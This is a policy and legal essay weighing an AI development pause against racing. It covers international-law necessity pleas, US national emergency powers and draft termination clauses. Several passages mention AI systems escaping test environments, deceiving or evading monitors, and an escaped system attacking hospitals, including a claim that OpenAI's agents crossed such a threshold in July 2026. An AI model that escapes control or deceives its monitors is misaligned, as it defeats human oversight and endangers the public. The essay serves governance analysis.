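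A halt by one country also has a limited chance of success. If Chinese developers are nine months behind and keep going, they will reach the point where the Americans stopped in about nine months. Casar says this is one reason some people, including some in the industry, object to a mandatory pause without an international agreement. The bill would require the government to seek such an agreement, but the pause would start whether or not one is reached. Stopping the country furthest ahead would still delay the most dangerous systems for a while. Racing would do even less to prevent loss of control, because those systems would arrive sooner.

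### Is a pause easier to undo?

People who favour a halt can argue that they need less proof than people who favour a race, because a mistaken pause is easier to correct. A company that delays training a model for a year loses time and money but can still train it later. Nobody can recall a model whose weights have spread across the internet, and a mistaken race could end in a disaster that leaves nobody to correct it.

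A pause also breaks fewer limits. An all-out race means setting aside safety constraints and imposing a risk on people who never agreed to it, many of them in other countries. A pause mostly restricts what companies may do with their own money and computers, and legislatures restrict companies all the time without claiming an emergency. Sanders's own comparisons are to actions taken under normal law. He told the Senate that the authorities would investigate a company whose toys killed children and close a restaurant that made its customers ill.

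If that is the right comparison, Sanders does not need to invoke an emergency to justify a pause. Congress can hold hearings, weigh the benefits and drawbacks, pass a law, and amend it if it proves to be a mistake. The supreme emergency doctrine concerns acts that are otherwise forbidden, and pausing an industry is not one of them, though destroying another country's data centres to enforce the pause might be.

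The argument from reversibility applies much better to the temporary pause than to the permanent ban. Congress could repeal the ban, but by then another country might have taken a lead that the United States could not overcome. A new department would also have its own reasons to keep its powers. Even the pause could be hard to undo, because it would last until the department had enough staff and had finished its rules, and a hostile president or Congress could easily prevent that.

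### What enforcement would take

The bill is also harsher than the word "pause" suggests. Besides superintelligence, it would ban any system with one of six "precursor" traits, such as the ability to automate AI research, deceive people or help design biological weapons. Reason points out that the bill would prohibit developing, possessing, funding or deploying such a system, even inside a company, and that its criminal penalties would cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones. Sanders and Casar themselves say that today's models can automate research and hack into computers, both of which are on the list, so the bill, read literally, would outlaw products that people already use.

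Casar says the bill would not pause all AI, and the sponsors could fix the problem by narrowing the list. Enforcement is a more lasting difficulty. At first, inspectors could watch a few companies with enormous data centres. But better chips will let smaller groups afford training runs of 10^25 operations, and better algorithms will let them build equally capable models below that threshold. To keep a permanent ban effective, the government would have to monitor more and more computers and the people who use them, possibly indefinitely.

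To stop AI development abroad, the United States would have to use persuasion or force. Export controls are a mild kind of force, but if a country refused to stop and the United States believed that humanity's survival was at stake, the same reasoning would support sabotage or bombing, so an emergency argument for a halt can also lead to war, as one for a race can.

Aschenbrenner's government project would involve surveillance too, though, since it would keep its researchers under constant watch. If an all-out race also needs surveillance, that counts against both policies, and the difference is how many people each would affect and for how long. A short pause limited to the largest training runs would affect few people, while a worldwide ban with no end date could affect almost everyone who owns powerful computers.

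### The cost of waiting

Delaying AI harms people too. Daniel Castro (2026), president of the technology policy think tank ITIF, called the ban "a profound mistake" because more capable AI could speed up medical research, raise productivity and lower costs for families. Amodei writes that his father died of a disease that researchers cured only a few years later. He thinks AI could cure most major diseases in five to ten years, so in his view a delay means some people will die who would otherwise have lived.

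About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI would eventually prevent a tenth of those deaths, which is a guess, delaying it by one year would result in six million more deaths. About eight billion people are alive, so by this rough calculation the delay would prevent more deaths than it caused if it lowered the chance of extinction by more than about 0.075 percentage points, or one in 1,300. Someone who thinks the risk is several per cent, and that a year of safety work would remove a noticeable part of it, should therefore accept the delay, while someone who thinks the risk is negligible should not.

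The calculation leaves out future generations, and counting them would strengthen the case for caution. It also leaves out everything AI might do for people besides keeping them alive, and it assumes that only the most advanced systems would bring benefits. Casar expects medical breakthroughs from AI that his bill would still allow. If he is right, delay would do less harm than the calculation implies.

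A permanent ban would incur the loss every year, so its supporters have to show either that narrower AI can provide most of the benefits or that nobody will ever learn to build superintelligence safely. Supporters of a one- or two-year pause only have to show that researchers would have useful work to do in the meantime, and Amodei's account of what they can learn from today's models suggests that they would.

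## Would international law excuse a state that pleaded necessity?

The plea of necessity is a defence in international law that excuses a breach committed to avert a grave and imminent peril. A government needs it only if it has broken an international obligation. Hungary pleaded necessity to excuse stopping work on a dam it had promised to build, and in 1997 the International Court of Justice (ICJ) said that by doing so Hungary had implied that its conduct would otherwise have been unlawful.

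Much of what advocates of racing propose would not break any international obligation. A country may repeal its own testing laws, release its companies from a voluntary accord, or spend as much as it likes on computers. Its rivals may object, but they usually have no legal claim, so the country doesn't need to plead necessity.

### What might a racing state breach?

A state racing to build AI might breach its duty to prevent serious harm across borders. The ICJ confirmed in a 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, and repeated in the Hungarian case, that states must ensure that activities under their control "respect the environment of other States". The judges had pollution in mind, but if AI agents escaped from an American laboratory and shut down hospitals in Brazil, Brazil could argue by analogy that the United States had failed to take reasonable care. Its argument would be stronger if American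 officials had waived tests that could have revealed the danger.

*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) argues that states already have a duty to regulate AI because it might cause human extinction. The argument starts from the precautionary principle, which holds that when an activity threatens serious or irreversible damage, scientific uncertainty is no reason to postpone preventive measures. Many environmental treaties include this principle, and the paper argues that it now applies to dangerous technologies in general. The paper combines it with the right to life, which obliges states not to kill people arbitrarily and to protect them from reasonably foreseeable threats. Human rights law does not bind companies directly, so the state must assess the risks of AI and supervise whoever builds it. The Inter-American Court of Human Rights has said that states can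 also be responsible for serious harm that activities on their territory cause to people abroad.

The scope of this duty is contested. Druzin and colleagues report that a World Trade Organization (WTO) panel found in 2006 that no international court had authoritatively recognised the precautionary principle as general or customary law. Some scholars confine the principle to the environment. The European Court of Human Rights has sometimes required a "real and immediate risk" to particular people, although it has also required states to regulate dangerous sites before anyone was hurt. In a case against Australia, the UN Human Rights Committee considered threats to life from rising seas 10 to 15 years away, but it did not find that Australia had violated the right to life. The argument that states must assess and supervise dangerous AI projects is fairly good, and much stronger than the argument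 that they must stop them.

A treaty could make a state's obligations clearer. Druzin and colleagues describe the Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI as the first binding treaty on the technology's risks. But it doesn't specifically address extinction, and it lets governments exempt activities that protect their national security. China took no part in negotiating it. A racing state would therefore find little in it to breach. If the United States and China agreed to require particular tests, however, skipping one would be an obvious breach.

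### The conditions in Article 25

*State responsibility* (International Law Commission, 2001) sets out the rules on necessity. It contains the Articles on State Responsibility, drafted by a UN body of legal experts, and an official commentary. The Articles are not a treaty, but the International Court of Justice had already held that the conditions for necessity in an earlier draft reflected customary law, which binds states generally.

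Under Article 25, a state may not plead necessity unless it satisfies all of these conditions:

1. Essential interest. The state is protecting something essential, such as its survival, its people's safety, its environment or an interest of the international community.
2. Grave and imminent peril. The evidence establishes the danger objectively. Some uncertainty about the future is acceptable, but a mere fear is not.
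3. Only way. No other lawful means would work, even a more expensive or less convenient one. Cooperation with other states counts as another means.
4. No serious harm to others' essential interests. This protects the states to which the obligation is owed and the international community as a whole.
5. No exclusion. The obligation itself doesn't rule out the plea, explicitly or implicitly. Many humanitarian rules do, because they exist for emergencies.
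6. No contribution. The state did not substantially help to bring about the situation.

The International Law Commission (ILC) worded its article on necessity negatively because it feared abuse, and it cites Germany's invasion of Belgium in 1914 as perhaps the classic example. The state making the plea has to prove its case. Russia had a stronger case in 1893, when it banned seal hunting in part of the high seas because unrestricted hunting threatened to exterminate the seals. The hunting season was about to begin, and Russia called the ban provisional and offered to negotiate a longer-term agreement with Britain. When the Ottoman Empire pleaded financial difficulty to explain a late payment to Russia, the arbitrators accepted the principle but thought it a "manifest exaggeration" to claim that paying six million francs would have endangered the empire.

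The fourth and sixth conditions make the plea much narrower than Walzer's moral doctrine, which allows a threatened community to destroy innocent people's most essential interests. *Necessity in International Law* (Manton, 2016) describes the plea as covering the breach of a duty owed to a "less imperilled State". This description is hard to apply to AI, because loss of control could endanger every country equally. The fourth condition has also become stricter. The draft that the ICJ applied in 1997 protected only the state owed the obligation, and the ILC later added the international community.

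### Articles 26 and 27

Article 26 bars a plea of necessity for any breach of a peremptory norm, a rule from which the international community of states permits no departure. The ILC lists the bans on aggression, genocide, slavery, racial discrimination, crimes against humanity and torture, as well as the right to self-determination. A systematic attack on civilians is a crime against humanity, so a modern government could not plead necessity for the kind of bombing campaign that Walzer's doctrine was meant to cover.

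Under Article 27, the obligation survives a successful plea. The state must comply again once the peril has passed, and must comply in part if the peril has only lessened. The article also leaves open whether the state owes compensation. The ILC thinks compensation is sometimes due, because otherwise a state could shift the cost of its own defence onto an innocent country.

Both rules assume limited damage. Neither would help much after a permanent loss of control, and no payment could make up for a catastrophe that killed most of the people owed compensation.

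### Hungary and the Danube dams

In 1977 Hungary and Czechoslovakia signed a treaty to build a system of dams on the Danube, mainly for electricity, navigation and flood protection. Hungary suspended work on the dam at Nagymaros in May 1989 and abandoned it that October. It feared that the project would damage Budapest's drinking water, lower the groundwater and destroy wildlife, and it pleaded a "state of ecological necessity".

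The ICJ readily accepted that Hungary's environment was an essential interest, but found that the peril was neither well enough established nor imminent. Hungary had spoken of "uncertainties" and asked for new studies. A committee of its Academy of Sciences had written that a trustworthy forecast would need at least five years of measurements after part of the system was complete. Both governments submitted extensive scientific evidence, but the Court did not need to decide which side's scientists were right, because the dangers were mostly long-term and uncertain and so could not be imminent.

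The Court added that a distant peril can still count as imminent if the evidence at the time shows that it is "certain and inevitable". This test is more generous than Walzer's because he would not accept a threat twenty years away, but it is also stricter because he lets leaders gamble on a judgement about what the enemy will do. A forecast that China might build superintelligence within two years would fail the Court's test because the outcome is uncertain, not because it is two years away. The same test would count against a government that broke a treaty to stop AI development, unless it had much better evidence that AI would cause extinction than forecasts that experts dispute.

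Hungary also had other options. The ICJ suggested Hungary could have regularly added gravel to the river below the dam to counter erosion, and treated river water for Budapest to drink. Water treatment would clearly have cost more, but the judges held that the extra cost did not matter. By that standard, a government could not excuse skipping a required safety test by showing that hiring enough people to do it quickly would have been expensive.

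Finally, the Court held that Hungary had helped to cause its own predicament, so even a proven state of necessity would not have excused it. Hungary signed the treaty after extensive studies, asked in 1983 for the work to go more slowly, asked in early 1989 for it to go faster, and suspended the work three months later. The ruling seems a little harsh, since scientific knowledge had improved and Hungary was changing its political system. But it is a serious obstacle for any government that speeds up a dangerous technology and then pleads necessity because of the danger.

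### Two verdicts on Argentina

Argentina's economy collapsed at the end of 2001. An emergency law passed in January 2002 ended gas companies' right to calculate their prices in dollars and adjust them for American inflation. Two American investors, CMS and LG&E, claimed that Argentina had broken its investment treaty with the United States. Argentina pleaded necessity under customary law and also relied on Article XI of the treaty, which permitted measures necessary for public order or "essential security interests".

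The CMS tribunal rejected both defences in 2005. It agreed that the crisis was severe, but found that the crisis had not led to total economic and social collapse. Economists had suggested several alternatives to the emergency measures, so those measures were not the only way to respond. The tribunal also found that Argentine governments had contributed substantially to the crisis through policies going back to the 1980s. It awarded CMS $133.2 million, according to the American Society of International Law.

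The following year, the LG&E tribunal reached a different verdict on the same crisis. It emphasised that almost a quarter of the workforce was unemployed, nearly half the population lived in poverty, and rioting had killed tens of people. It reasoned that an economic collapse can be as serious as a military invasion. It excused Argentina from 1 December 2001, when the government restricted bank withdrawals, to 26 April 2003, which it treated as the date of President Kirchner's election. LG&E had to bear its own losses for those seventeen months, and Argentina's obligations resumed the next day. The tribunal declined to base the dates on the emergency law, because Argentina had extended the law several times and it was still in force.

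The tribunals disagreed most about the "only way" requirement. The CMS tribunal held that the existence of alternatives defeated the plea, while the LG&E tribunal found it sufficient that Argentina had to make some broad and rapid response, even if it could have designed that response differently. Advocates of racing would prefer the LG&E approach, which would let a government argue that it had to do something about a rival without showing that it had to drop a particular test.

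The CMS approach is closer to what the ILC wrote. The LG&E tribunal also said that the investors had not proved that Argentina contributed to the crisis, although Argentina was making the plea. *International Investment Law and the Host State's Power to Handle Economic Crises* argues that this put the burden of proof on the wrong side. LG&E is therefore a weak precedent for customary law, and the tribunal relied mainly on Article XI, using Article 25 only as support.

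Later decisions separated the two defences. A committee reviewing the CMS award found that the tribunal had made a "manifest error of law" by confusing the treaty clause with the stricter customary rules. IISD's *CMS v. Argentina* explains that a state relying on such a clause need not satisfy Article 25, but that the committee had no power to correct the tribunal's error. Other committees annulled awards to two more investors, Sempra and Enron. Mondaq's *The recent annulments of two ICSID arbitral awards in Sempra* says these annulments prolonged the uncertainty about how to interpret such clauses. A loosely worded security clause in an AI treaty might therefore excuse a racing state when Article 25 would not.

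### Self-defence and other exceptions

Governments can also plead other defences, such as self-defence, which have different conditions. The UN Charter preserves the right of self-defence against an armed attack. Some lawyers extend this to an attack that is about to happen, but a rival that trains a powerful AI system has not attacked anyone. Webster's strict test for pre-emption arose from an incident in 1837, when British forces entered the United States and destroyed the *Caroline*, a ship supplying Canadian rebels. The ILC says the incident really involved necessity, though people often cite it as a case of self-defence, and that the law on the use of force was very different then. The incident is therefore a poor precedent for bombing a data centre today.

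The ICJ's 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons came closest to the idea of supreme emergency. The judges found that using nuclear weapons would generally violate the laws of war, but they could not decide whether it would be lawful in "an extreme circumstance of self-defence", with a state's survival at stake. They split seven to seven, and the president's casting vote settled the wording. Because the Court left the question open, the opinion does not prove that survival overrides the law, though an advocate of racing might cite it that way. The opinion also concerned self-defence, so it offers little help to a state that nobody has attacked.

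Trade law is more lenient. Under the main WTO agreement on goods, a government may take action "which it considers necessary" for its essential security interests during a war or other emergency in international relations. In 2019, a WTO panel ruling on a dispute between Ukraine and Russia held that panels may check whether such an emergency exists. The exception might cover controls on chip exports, but it excuses only breaches of trade rules, not the harm done by an unsafe AI system.

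Human rights treaties let governments temporarily suspend, or "derogate from", some rights. Under the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a government must officially proclaim an emergency that "threatens the life of the nation", go no further than the situation strictly requires, and inform the other parties to the treaty. It might use a derogation to restrict AI researchers' travel, but it can never derogate from the right to life. If Druzin and colleagues are correct that this right requires states to regulate dangerous AI, declaring an emergency would not remove that duty.

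### A state that skips required safeguards

Suppose the United States and China have signed a treaty under which outside evaluators must test every AI system above a certain size before anyone uses it. American intelligence agencies then report that China is weeks away from superintelligence. The United States skips the required tests on its own system, reaches superintelligence first and pleads necessity.

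National survival is clearly an essential interest. The peril is harder to prove, but suppose the United States has strong evidence of what the Chinese system could do and how China means to use it.

The United States would still have to show that breaking the treaty was the only way to avert the danger. It might instead have demanded an inspection, strengthened its defences or tested its system faster. The treaty might also allow it to withdraw. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, for example, lets a country leave on three months' notice if extraordinary events threaten its "supreme interests". If the AI treaty had a similar clause, the United States would need to plead necessity only if the danger would arrive before the notice period ended. If China had seriously violated the treaty, the United States might be entitled to suspend or end it without pleading necessity. It would then no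 longer owe China any tests, but it would still have its general duties to everyone else.

The fourth condition is probably the hardest to meet, because losing control of an untested superintelligence could destroy the essential interests of every country. American lawyers could reply that a risk is not yet an impairment, and that nobody loses anything if the system works. The wording of Article 25 gives them some support. But the ILC requires a reasonable assessment of all the interests at stake, and an assessment made at the time has to include risks. Its rule on distress, a similar plea for people who break the law to save lives in their care, excludes acts likely to create a comparable or greater peril. One of its examples is a damaged nuclear submarine that might contaminate the port where it seeks refuge.

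The treaty might also exclude the plea implicitly. Its purpose would be to keep safeguards in place while the two countries feared each other, so their fear could hardly justify suspending the safeguards. The drafters could avoid any argument by excluding the plea explicitly.

The last question is whether the United States helped to create the danger. If the United States had spent years trying to dominate AI, China could say that it had only responded. A contribution rules out the plea only if it is substantial, and American lawyers could answer that China would have built the system anyway. A government that had limited its own program and made serious offers to its rival would have a much better answer than one that had raced from the beginning. Together, these conditions make the plea very unlikely to succeed.

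### A state that sabotages a rival's project

If the United States kept to the treaty but bombed a Chinese data centre to stop the project, it could not plead necessity. The ILC states that Article 25 does not cover the use of force, which has its own rules. Article 26 would also bar the plea for an act of aggression. The United States would instead need a valid claim of self-defence or authorisation from the UN Security Council, where China has a veto.

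The law is less clear on a cyberattack that only disables computers, because lawyers disagree about when such an attack counts as force. If it doesn't, it may still violate China's sovereignty, and the United States could then at least plead necessity.

The most useful precedent is the *Torrey Canyon* oil spill. In March 1967 the tanker ran aground off Cornwall, outside British territorial waters, and its oil threatened the English coast. After other methods failed, the British government bombed the wreck to burn the remaining oil. According to the International Law Commission, no country protested, and states later agreed on a convention for similar cases.

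An escaped AI system that was attacking hospitals and power grids abroad would pose a fairly similar danger. A government that asked the host country to stop the system before disabling the servers it was running on would have a respectable plea of necessity. It might still have to compensate the servers' other users.

Sabotaging an unfinished project is more like Hungary's case, because the harm is only predicted. China could also argue that the project was essential to its own security, in which case the attack would fail the fourth condition. And if the United States was building the same technology, it would have trouble denying that it had contributed to the race. A country that had stayed out of the race would have a stronger plea.

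The ICJ held in Hungary's case that a state is not the sole judge of whether it acted out of necessity. But neither the United States nor China accepts the Court's compulsory jurisdiction, so a dispute between them would probably never reach it. Other governments would have to decide whether to believe the plea. The accused state would need to show them what it knew about the rival's project, and it might be unwilling to do that if it had kept its intelligence and its own program secret.

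## How do declared emergencies end, and what would end one over AI?

In the United States, a president can declare a national emergency alone, and it lasts as long as presidents keep renewing it. Congress didn't intend this when it passed the National Emergencies Act in 1976, after a Senate committee found that four old emergencies were still in force, including one that Franklin Roosevelt had declared during the banking crisis of 1933. Emergency laws gave presidents about 470 special powers.

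### The National Emergencies Act

A declaration under the Act only unlocks powers that Congress has written into other laws, and the president has to name the ones the government will use. The emergency ends if the president ends it, if Congress passes a joint resolution ending it, or if the president doesn't renew it by its anniversary. To renew it, the president publishes a notice in the 90 days before the anniversary that the emergency continues and sends the notice to Congress. The Act requires no new evidence and no vote.

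Congress had more control under the original Act, which let the two houses end an emergency by a resolution that the president could not veto. The Supreme Court ruled against that kind of resolution in 1983, and since 1985 Congress has needed a joint resolution, which the president can veto. In 2019 both houses voted to end Trump's emergency at the Mexican border, but The Preamble's *Forty-Eight Emergencies and Counting* notes that Trump vetoed the resolution and Congress lacked the two-thirds majorities to override him. Congress did end the Covid-19 emergency in April 2023, with the agreement of President Biden, who had already planned to end it a month later. Each house is also supposed to consider a vote on every emergency every six months, but Congress has mostly ignored this duty.

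According to The Preamble, 48 national emergencies are in force. There were around 40 when Trump's second term began (Little, 2025), and by June 2025 he was declaring them faster than any other president (Lonsdorf, 2025). The oldest dates from November 1979, when Jimmy Carter froze Iranian government property during the hostage crisis. Iran freed the hostages in January 1981, but every president since has renewed the emergency.

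Many emergencies do end, however. The Brennan Center's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act* (2026) lists 33 declared between November 1979 and September 2001, and only nine of them were still in force in 2026. Some of the others ended because a broader emergency replaced them, but several ended because the reason for them had gone. The one over Nicaragua ended in March 1990, weeks after the Sandinista government lost an election, and the one over South Africa ended in July 1991, while the country was dismantling apartheid. The emergencies over drug trafficking, terrorism and the spread of weapons of mass destruction are still in force. No election or surrender could show that those dangers were over, and the same would probably be true of an emergency over AI.

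### The energy emergency

The closest thing to an AI emergency in American law is the national energy emergency that Trump declared on 20 January 2025. The order (Federal Register, 2025) never mentions AI, but it predicts that the energy shortage will get much worse because of demand from "the next generation of technology". It directs agencies to use any lawful emergency powers to speed up energy projects, including emergency procedures under the Clean Water Act and the Endangered Species Act. Its definition of energy includes coal, oil, gas and uranium but omits wind and sunlight, which is hard to reconcile with a desperate shortage of electricity. The order does not say what would end the emergency.

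Later documents make the connection with AI explicit. The Trump administration's April 2025 order, *Strengthening the Reliability and Security of the United States Electric Grid* (2025), attributes a surge in electricity demand partly to AI data centres and tells the Energy Department to issue emergency orders to power plants more quickly. In April 2026 Trump signed five more documents on energy supplies and equipment. The one on coal, published in the Federal Register as *Presidential Determination No. 2026-08* (2026), says that without enough coal power the country will lack the stable electricity that AI needs.

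Trump renewed the emergency in January 2026, so it will expire on 20 January 2027 unless the president renews it again. The Federal Register notice, *Continuation of the National Emergency With Respect to Energy* (2026), blames the previous administration and the policies of some states. It gives no figures for supply or demand and does not specify how much energy would be enough.

Opponents have had some success in court against one use of these powers. J.H. Campbell, an old coal plant in Michigan, was due to close in May 2025, but the Energy Department used the Federal Power Act to order it to stay open. The order was temporary, but the department kept replacing it. By May 2026 Dana Nessel, Michigan's attorney general, was contesting the fifth order, which ran for about three months. Michigan and several environmental groups argued that the department could use this power only when an emergency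 was imminent, as Inside Climate News reports.

On 11 September 2026 a federal appeals court unanimously agreed that the department had exceeded its authority. Judge Cornelia Pillard called the emergency power "a narrow, last-resort backstop" (PBS News, *Federal court rejects Trump administration order keeping Michigan coal plant open*, 2026). The department replied that its orders had prevented blackouts and probably saved hundreds of lives during bad weather. In December the court rejected the department's attempt to overturn the decision (Howland, *DC Circuit rejects DOE bid to overturn Campbell coal plant decision*, 2026).

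The judges applied something close to the doctrine's conditions of imminence and necessity, and they did not simply accept the government's word. But they ruled sixteen months after the planned closure, when keeping the plant open had already cost about $259 million. Their ruling covered only the Federal Power Act, so the national energy emergency remains in force.

According to the Oregon Department of Justice's *Energy Emergency Executive Order*, a group of states sued in May 2025 to challenge the emergency order itself, objecting that agencies were using it to cut short environmental and historical reviews. In October 2026 a judge was still considering whether to dismiss the case. Law360's *States' Suit Over Trump Energy EO Sparks Broader Questions* reports that the judge was worried about how courts should handle one order that leads to hundreds of agency decisions.

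### The Defense Production Act and the steel mills

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950, during the Korean War, to let the president direct industry for national defence. The government can collect information from companies, require them to fill its orders first, and support production with grants, loans and purchase commitments. Most of these powers don't depend on a declared emergency, but a declaration can make them easier to use. In his coal determination, Trump cited the energy emergency, among other reasons, for waiving the usual conditions for financial support, which include notifying Congress first.

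Grabow (2026) argues in *The Defense Production Act* that presidents of both parties have turned the Act into a general-purpose economic tool by stretching the meaning of national defence. Its uses in AI policy support this claim. In January 2024, the Biden administration was using it to make AI developers share their safety test results (Boak, 2024, *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act*). Two years later, the Trump administration threatened to use it to override the limits a company had placed on its own technology.

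On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until that Friday to accept the Pentagon's terms for using its AI, or face an order under the Defense Production Act. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had repeatedly expressed ethical concerns about unchecked government use of AI. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*, writes that the legal answer depends on what the government demands, and that the Act's ambiguities help both sides. An order to supply an existing product to the military first would be an ordinary use of the Act. An order to build a new version without safeguards would be much harder to justify. That Friday, Trump instead told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, according to a New York Times report reposted by Currier (2026) in *Trump Orders Government to Stop Using Anthropic After Pentagon Standoff*.

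The Supreme Court set the main limit on claims of emergency power in 1952. President Truman had seized most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike, arguing that the war in Korea depended on steel. Congress had considered and rejected giving presidents a similar power in 1947. The Court ruled six to three that Truman had acted without authority. Justice Robert Jackson warned that emergency powers "would tend to kindle emergencies" (quoted in Diamond 2026, *One Emergency After Another*). The steelworkers then went on strike for about seven weeks, and the United States kept fighting in Korea.

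A president therefore can't seize an AI company just by announcing that China must not win. The government needs a law that permits the seizure, and most disputes will be about how much an existing law allows, as the dispute with Anthropic was.

The government can also influence companies informally. In *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*, Constantin (2026) reported in July that the administration was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. In *As AI models break free, White House works with firms*, Tucker (2026) described secret safety measures that officials and companies were working on together. These arrangements may be sensible, but informal measures have no anniversary by which someone must renew them.

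### Can law control an emergency?

Carl Schmitt, a German jurist who later joined the Nazi party, argued in *Political Theology* (1922) that no rule can describe in advance every danger a state might face. In his view, somebody therefore has to decide that an emergency exists and what to do about it, and whoever decides has the real power. The book opens with the claim "Sovereign is he who decides on the exception". That person would presumably also decide when the emergency is over.

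The American renewal notices give this view some support, since a president can issue one without anyone's consent. The Campbell ruling counts against it, because Congress had given the judges a standard to apply, and they found that there was no emergency even though the government insisted there was. Schmitt was right that a law can't list every emergency, but it can specify who decides whether one exists, what evidence they need and how soon somebody else must check the decision.

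The Italian philosopher Giorgio Agamben argues in *State of Exception* (2003) that governments have made emergency rule a normal way of governing. One of his examples is the German decree of February 1933 that suspended civil liberties and stayed in force until the Nazi regime fell twelve years later. The long list of American emergencies supports his argument less than its length suggests, because most Americans never notice them. Of the 33 that began by September 2001, 31 involved a law that presidents mainly use for economic sanctions.

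Agamben may also underestimate how often emergencies end. In February 2020 he called Italy's first measures against Covid-19 unfounded. Italy's state of emergency lasted a long time, about two years, but it did end. Anyone could follow the numbers of infections and deaths, so the public had some basis for demanding an end to the restrictions. People have no comparable figures for the danger of a rival's AI.

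In *The Emergency Constitution* (2004), written after the attacks of September 2001, the American legal scholar Bruce Ackerman proposes making an emergency harder to extend the longer it lasts. The executive could act alone only until the legislature can meet. A simple majority could then extend the emergency for about two months. The next two months would need 60 per cent, the two after that 70 per cent, and every later extension 80 per cent. At that last stage, 21 members of a 100-member legislature could end the emergency by voting against an extension.

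Under the National Emergencies Act, a president can extend an emergency past its first anniversary with one notice. Ackerman's rules would by then have required 80 per cent of the legislature to approve it about three times. Those rules might be too strict for an AI project that takes several years, but Congress would have time to debate and authorize such a project through ordinary legislation.

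In *Chaos and Rules* (2003), Oren Gross, another legal scholar, argues that officials facing an extreme danger may break the law if they admit it openly. The public then decides whether to punish them or to excuse them through a pardon, an acquittal or a new law. Because the law stays in force throughout, it never has to be restored. The act remains a wrong, as in Walzer's view of dirty hands.

Gross's approach would suit an official who shut down servers without legal authority to stop an escaped AI system from using them to attack hospitals. It would work badly for a secret project lasting years, because the public can't judge something it doesn't know about. A government that gained a decisive advantage by breaking the law might also be too powerful for anyone to punish.

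### Why an AI emergency would be hard to end

Nobody has agreed on what winning the AI race would mean, so a government that reached AGI could say that the real goal was superintelligence, and then that it needed a better superintelligence than its rival's. Trump's September order broadened the official term "super intelligence" to cover all AI, so the term doesn't define an end point either. The energy emergency has a similar problem because it rests partly on demand from data centres that the government wants companies to build, so the policy's success can prolong the emergency.

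A country must also defend its lead, since a rival that keeps working will catch up if the leader stops. The argument for racing would therefore be just as strong after the United States took the lead as before. Only a decisive advantage would end the danger posed by the rival, and by then other institutions might be unable to make the government give up its emergency powers. Without that advantage, the emergency could become as permanent as the nuclear one Walzer described.

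Secrecy makes it harder to learn that the danger has passed, as it did for most of the people building the atomic bomb after Germany had failed to build one. An AI project would hide its own progress and what its spies knew about the rival. Legislators who suspected that the emergency was over would have to take the word of the officials running the project.

Those officials would probably have reasons to continue. An agency created for a race has a budget and staff to protect, and its contractors have orders to fill. Officials could also want to continue in good faith, since people who have spent years preparing for a danger tend to notice the evidence for it, and few will want to be responsible for stopping too early. Britain expanded its bombing of cities after the danger of defeat had passed, partly because it had the bombers by then.

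### Five possible termination conditions

The simplest termination condition, or stated end point, is a fixed date, because anyone can tell when it has passed without access to secret intelligence. But the date is unrelated to the danger, so the powers might expire when they are most needed, and people will always want a way to extend them. A fixed date is therefore a serious limit only if extension is difficult, as when it requires a vote of Congress rather than just a notice from the president.

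A verified agreement with the rival would be the best ending, because it would remove the reason for the emergency as well as the emergency powers. An agreement should therefore be enough to end the emergency, but the lack of one should not be enough to prolong it. Negotiations might take many years, the rival could keep the emergency going by refusing to sign, and a government that enjoyed its emergency powers would have a reason to negotiate badly.

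Nobody can prove that a rival isn't racing, because it could have a secret project. Suppose intelligence agencies think there is an 80 per cent chance that it does. They search every three months, and each search would find a real project 30 per cent of the time. If every search finds nothing, the probability falls below one half after four searches and to about 5 per cent after twelve. (This assumes that the searches are independent and never produce false alarms.) The probability never reaches zero, so officials who demand certainty, as General Groves did about Germany, will never declare the emergency over.

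The government should have to prove that the rival *is* racing, with the required probability set in advance. If the standard were "more likely than not", the emergency in this example would end after a year. A lower standard would be safer only if false alarms did little harm, which is doubtful with AI.

A risk threshold concerns the country's own AI, so it is the only condition on the list that directly addresses the danger created by racing. The government would agree beforehand to stop if, for example, a system escaped from its test environment or deceived its monitors. OpenAI's agents would have crossed that threshold in July 2026. But the developer would usually be the first to know, and a government in a hurry could weaken the definition or cancel the tests that would reveal a problem. A stop would not halt the rival's project, so officials would face strong pressure to start again.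 The threshold has to be specific, and somebody other than the developer has to decide when work can resume.

Independent review could prevent some of these abuses. The Campbell case shows that judges can reject a claimed emergency when a law gives them a clear test, but they may do so more than a year late. Judges also tend to defer to the executive on national security. The special court that approves surveillance of foreign agents has historically granted almost all of the government's requests, usually after hearing only from the government. Review is more useful if the powers expire while the judges deliberate, and if somebody with access to the evidence argues against the government.

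### A sample clause

None of these conditions is good enough alone, but they can compensate for each other's weaknesses. An American law might combine them like this:

1. The president may suspend an AI safety requirement because of a foreign rival only by a public declaration. The declaration must name the rival state, the capability that the president fears it will reach, and every requirement that the president is suspending.
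2. The declaration expires after 60 days. Congress may extend it for 90 days at a time, by a simple majority the first time, three-fifths the second time and three-quarters after that.
3. Before each extension, the government must convince three federal judges that the rival will more likely than not reach the named capability within a year, and that no safer measure would avert the danger. The judges must see every intelligence agency's estimate, including dissents, and hear from a security-cleared lawyer who opposes the extension.
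4. The declaration ends early if inspectors begin verifying an agreement that covers the named capability.
5. If an AI system that skipped a required test escapes from its authorised environment or evades monitoring, its developer must stop training and using it. Work may resume only after evaluators whom the developer neither chose nor paid certify that the fault is gone. Nobody may sell or publish a system before it passes the tests it skipped.
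6. When the declaration ends, every suspended requirement applies again. Developers have 90 days to complete the missed tests and must switch off any system that fails them. The president may not make another declaration about the same state for a year unless three-quarters of each house agree.

The first three periods last 240 days, so the three-quarters rule would apply after about eight months. That gives a government time to deal with a sudden discovery, but it would have to run a longer race under ordinary law.

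### How might a government evade it?

A president could most easily evade the clause by declaring a new emergency when the old one expired. The last part of the clause prevents this for the same rival, but the president could name a different country and get another 60 days without convincing any judge. A developer could train a dangerous system in that time. The ban on selling or publishing untested systems would reduce the damage, but would not protect anyone from a system that escaped from the developer's own computers.

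Another danger is selective intelligence, which misled RAND's analysts during the missile gap. The clause gives the judges all the estimates, but it can't correct a mistake that every agency makes. It would at least require officials to state which capability they expected the rival to reach and by when. If the rival had not reached it by then, the judges would have good reason to doubt the next forecast.

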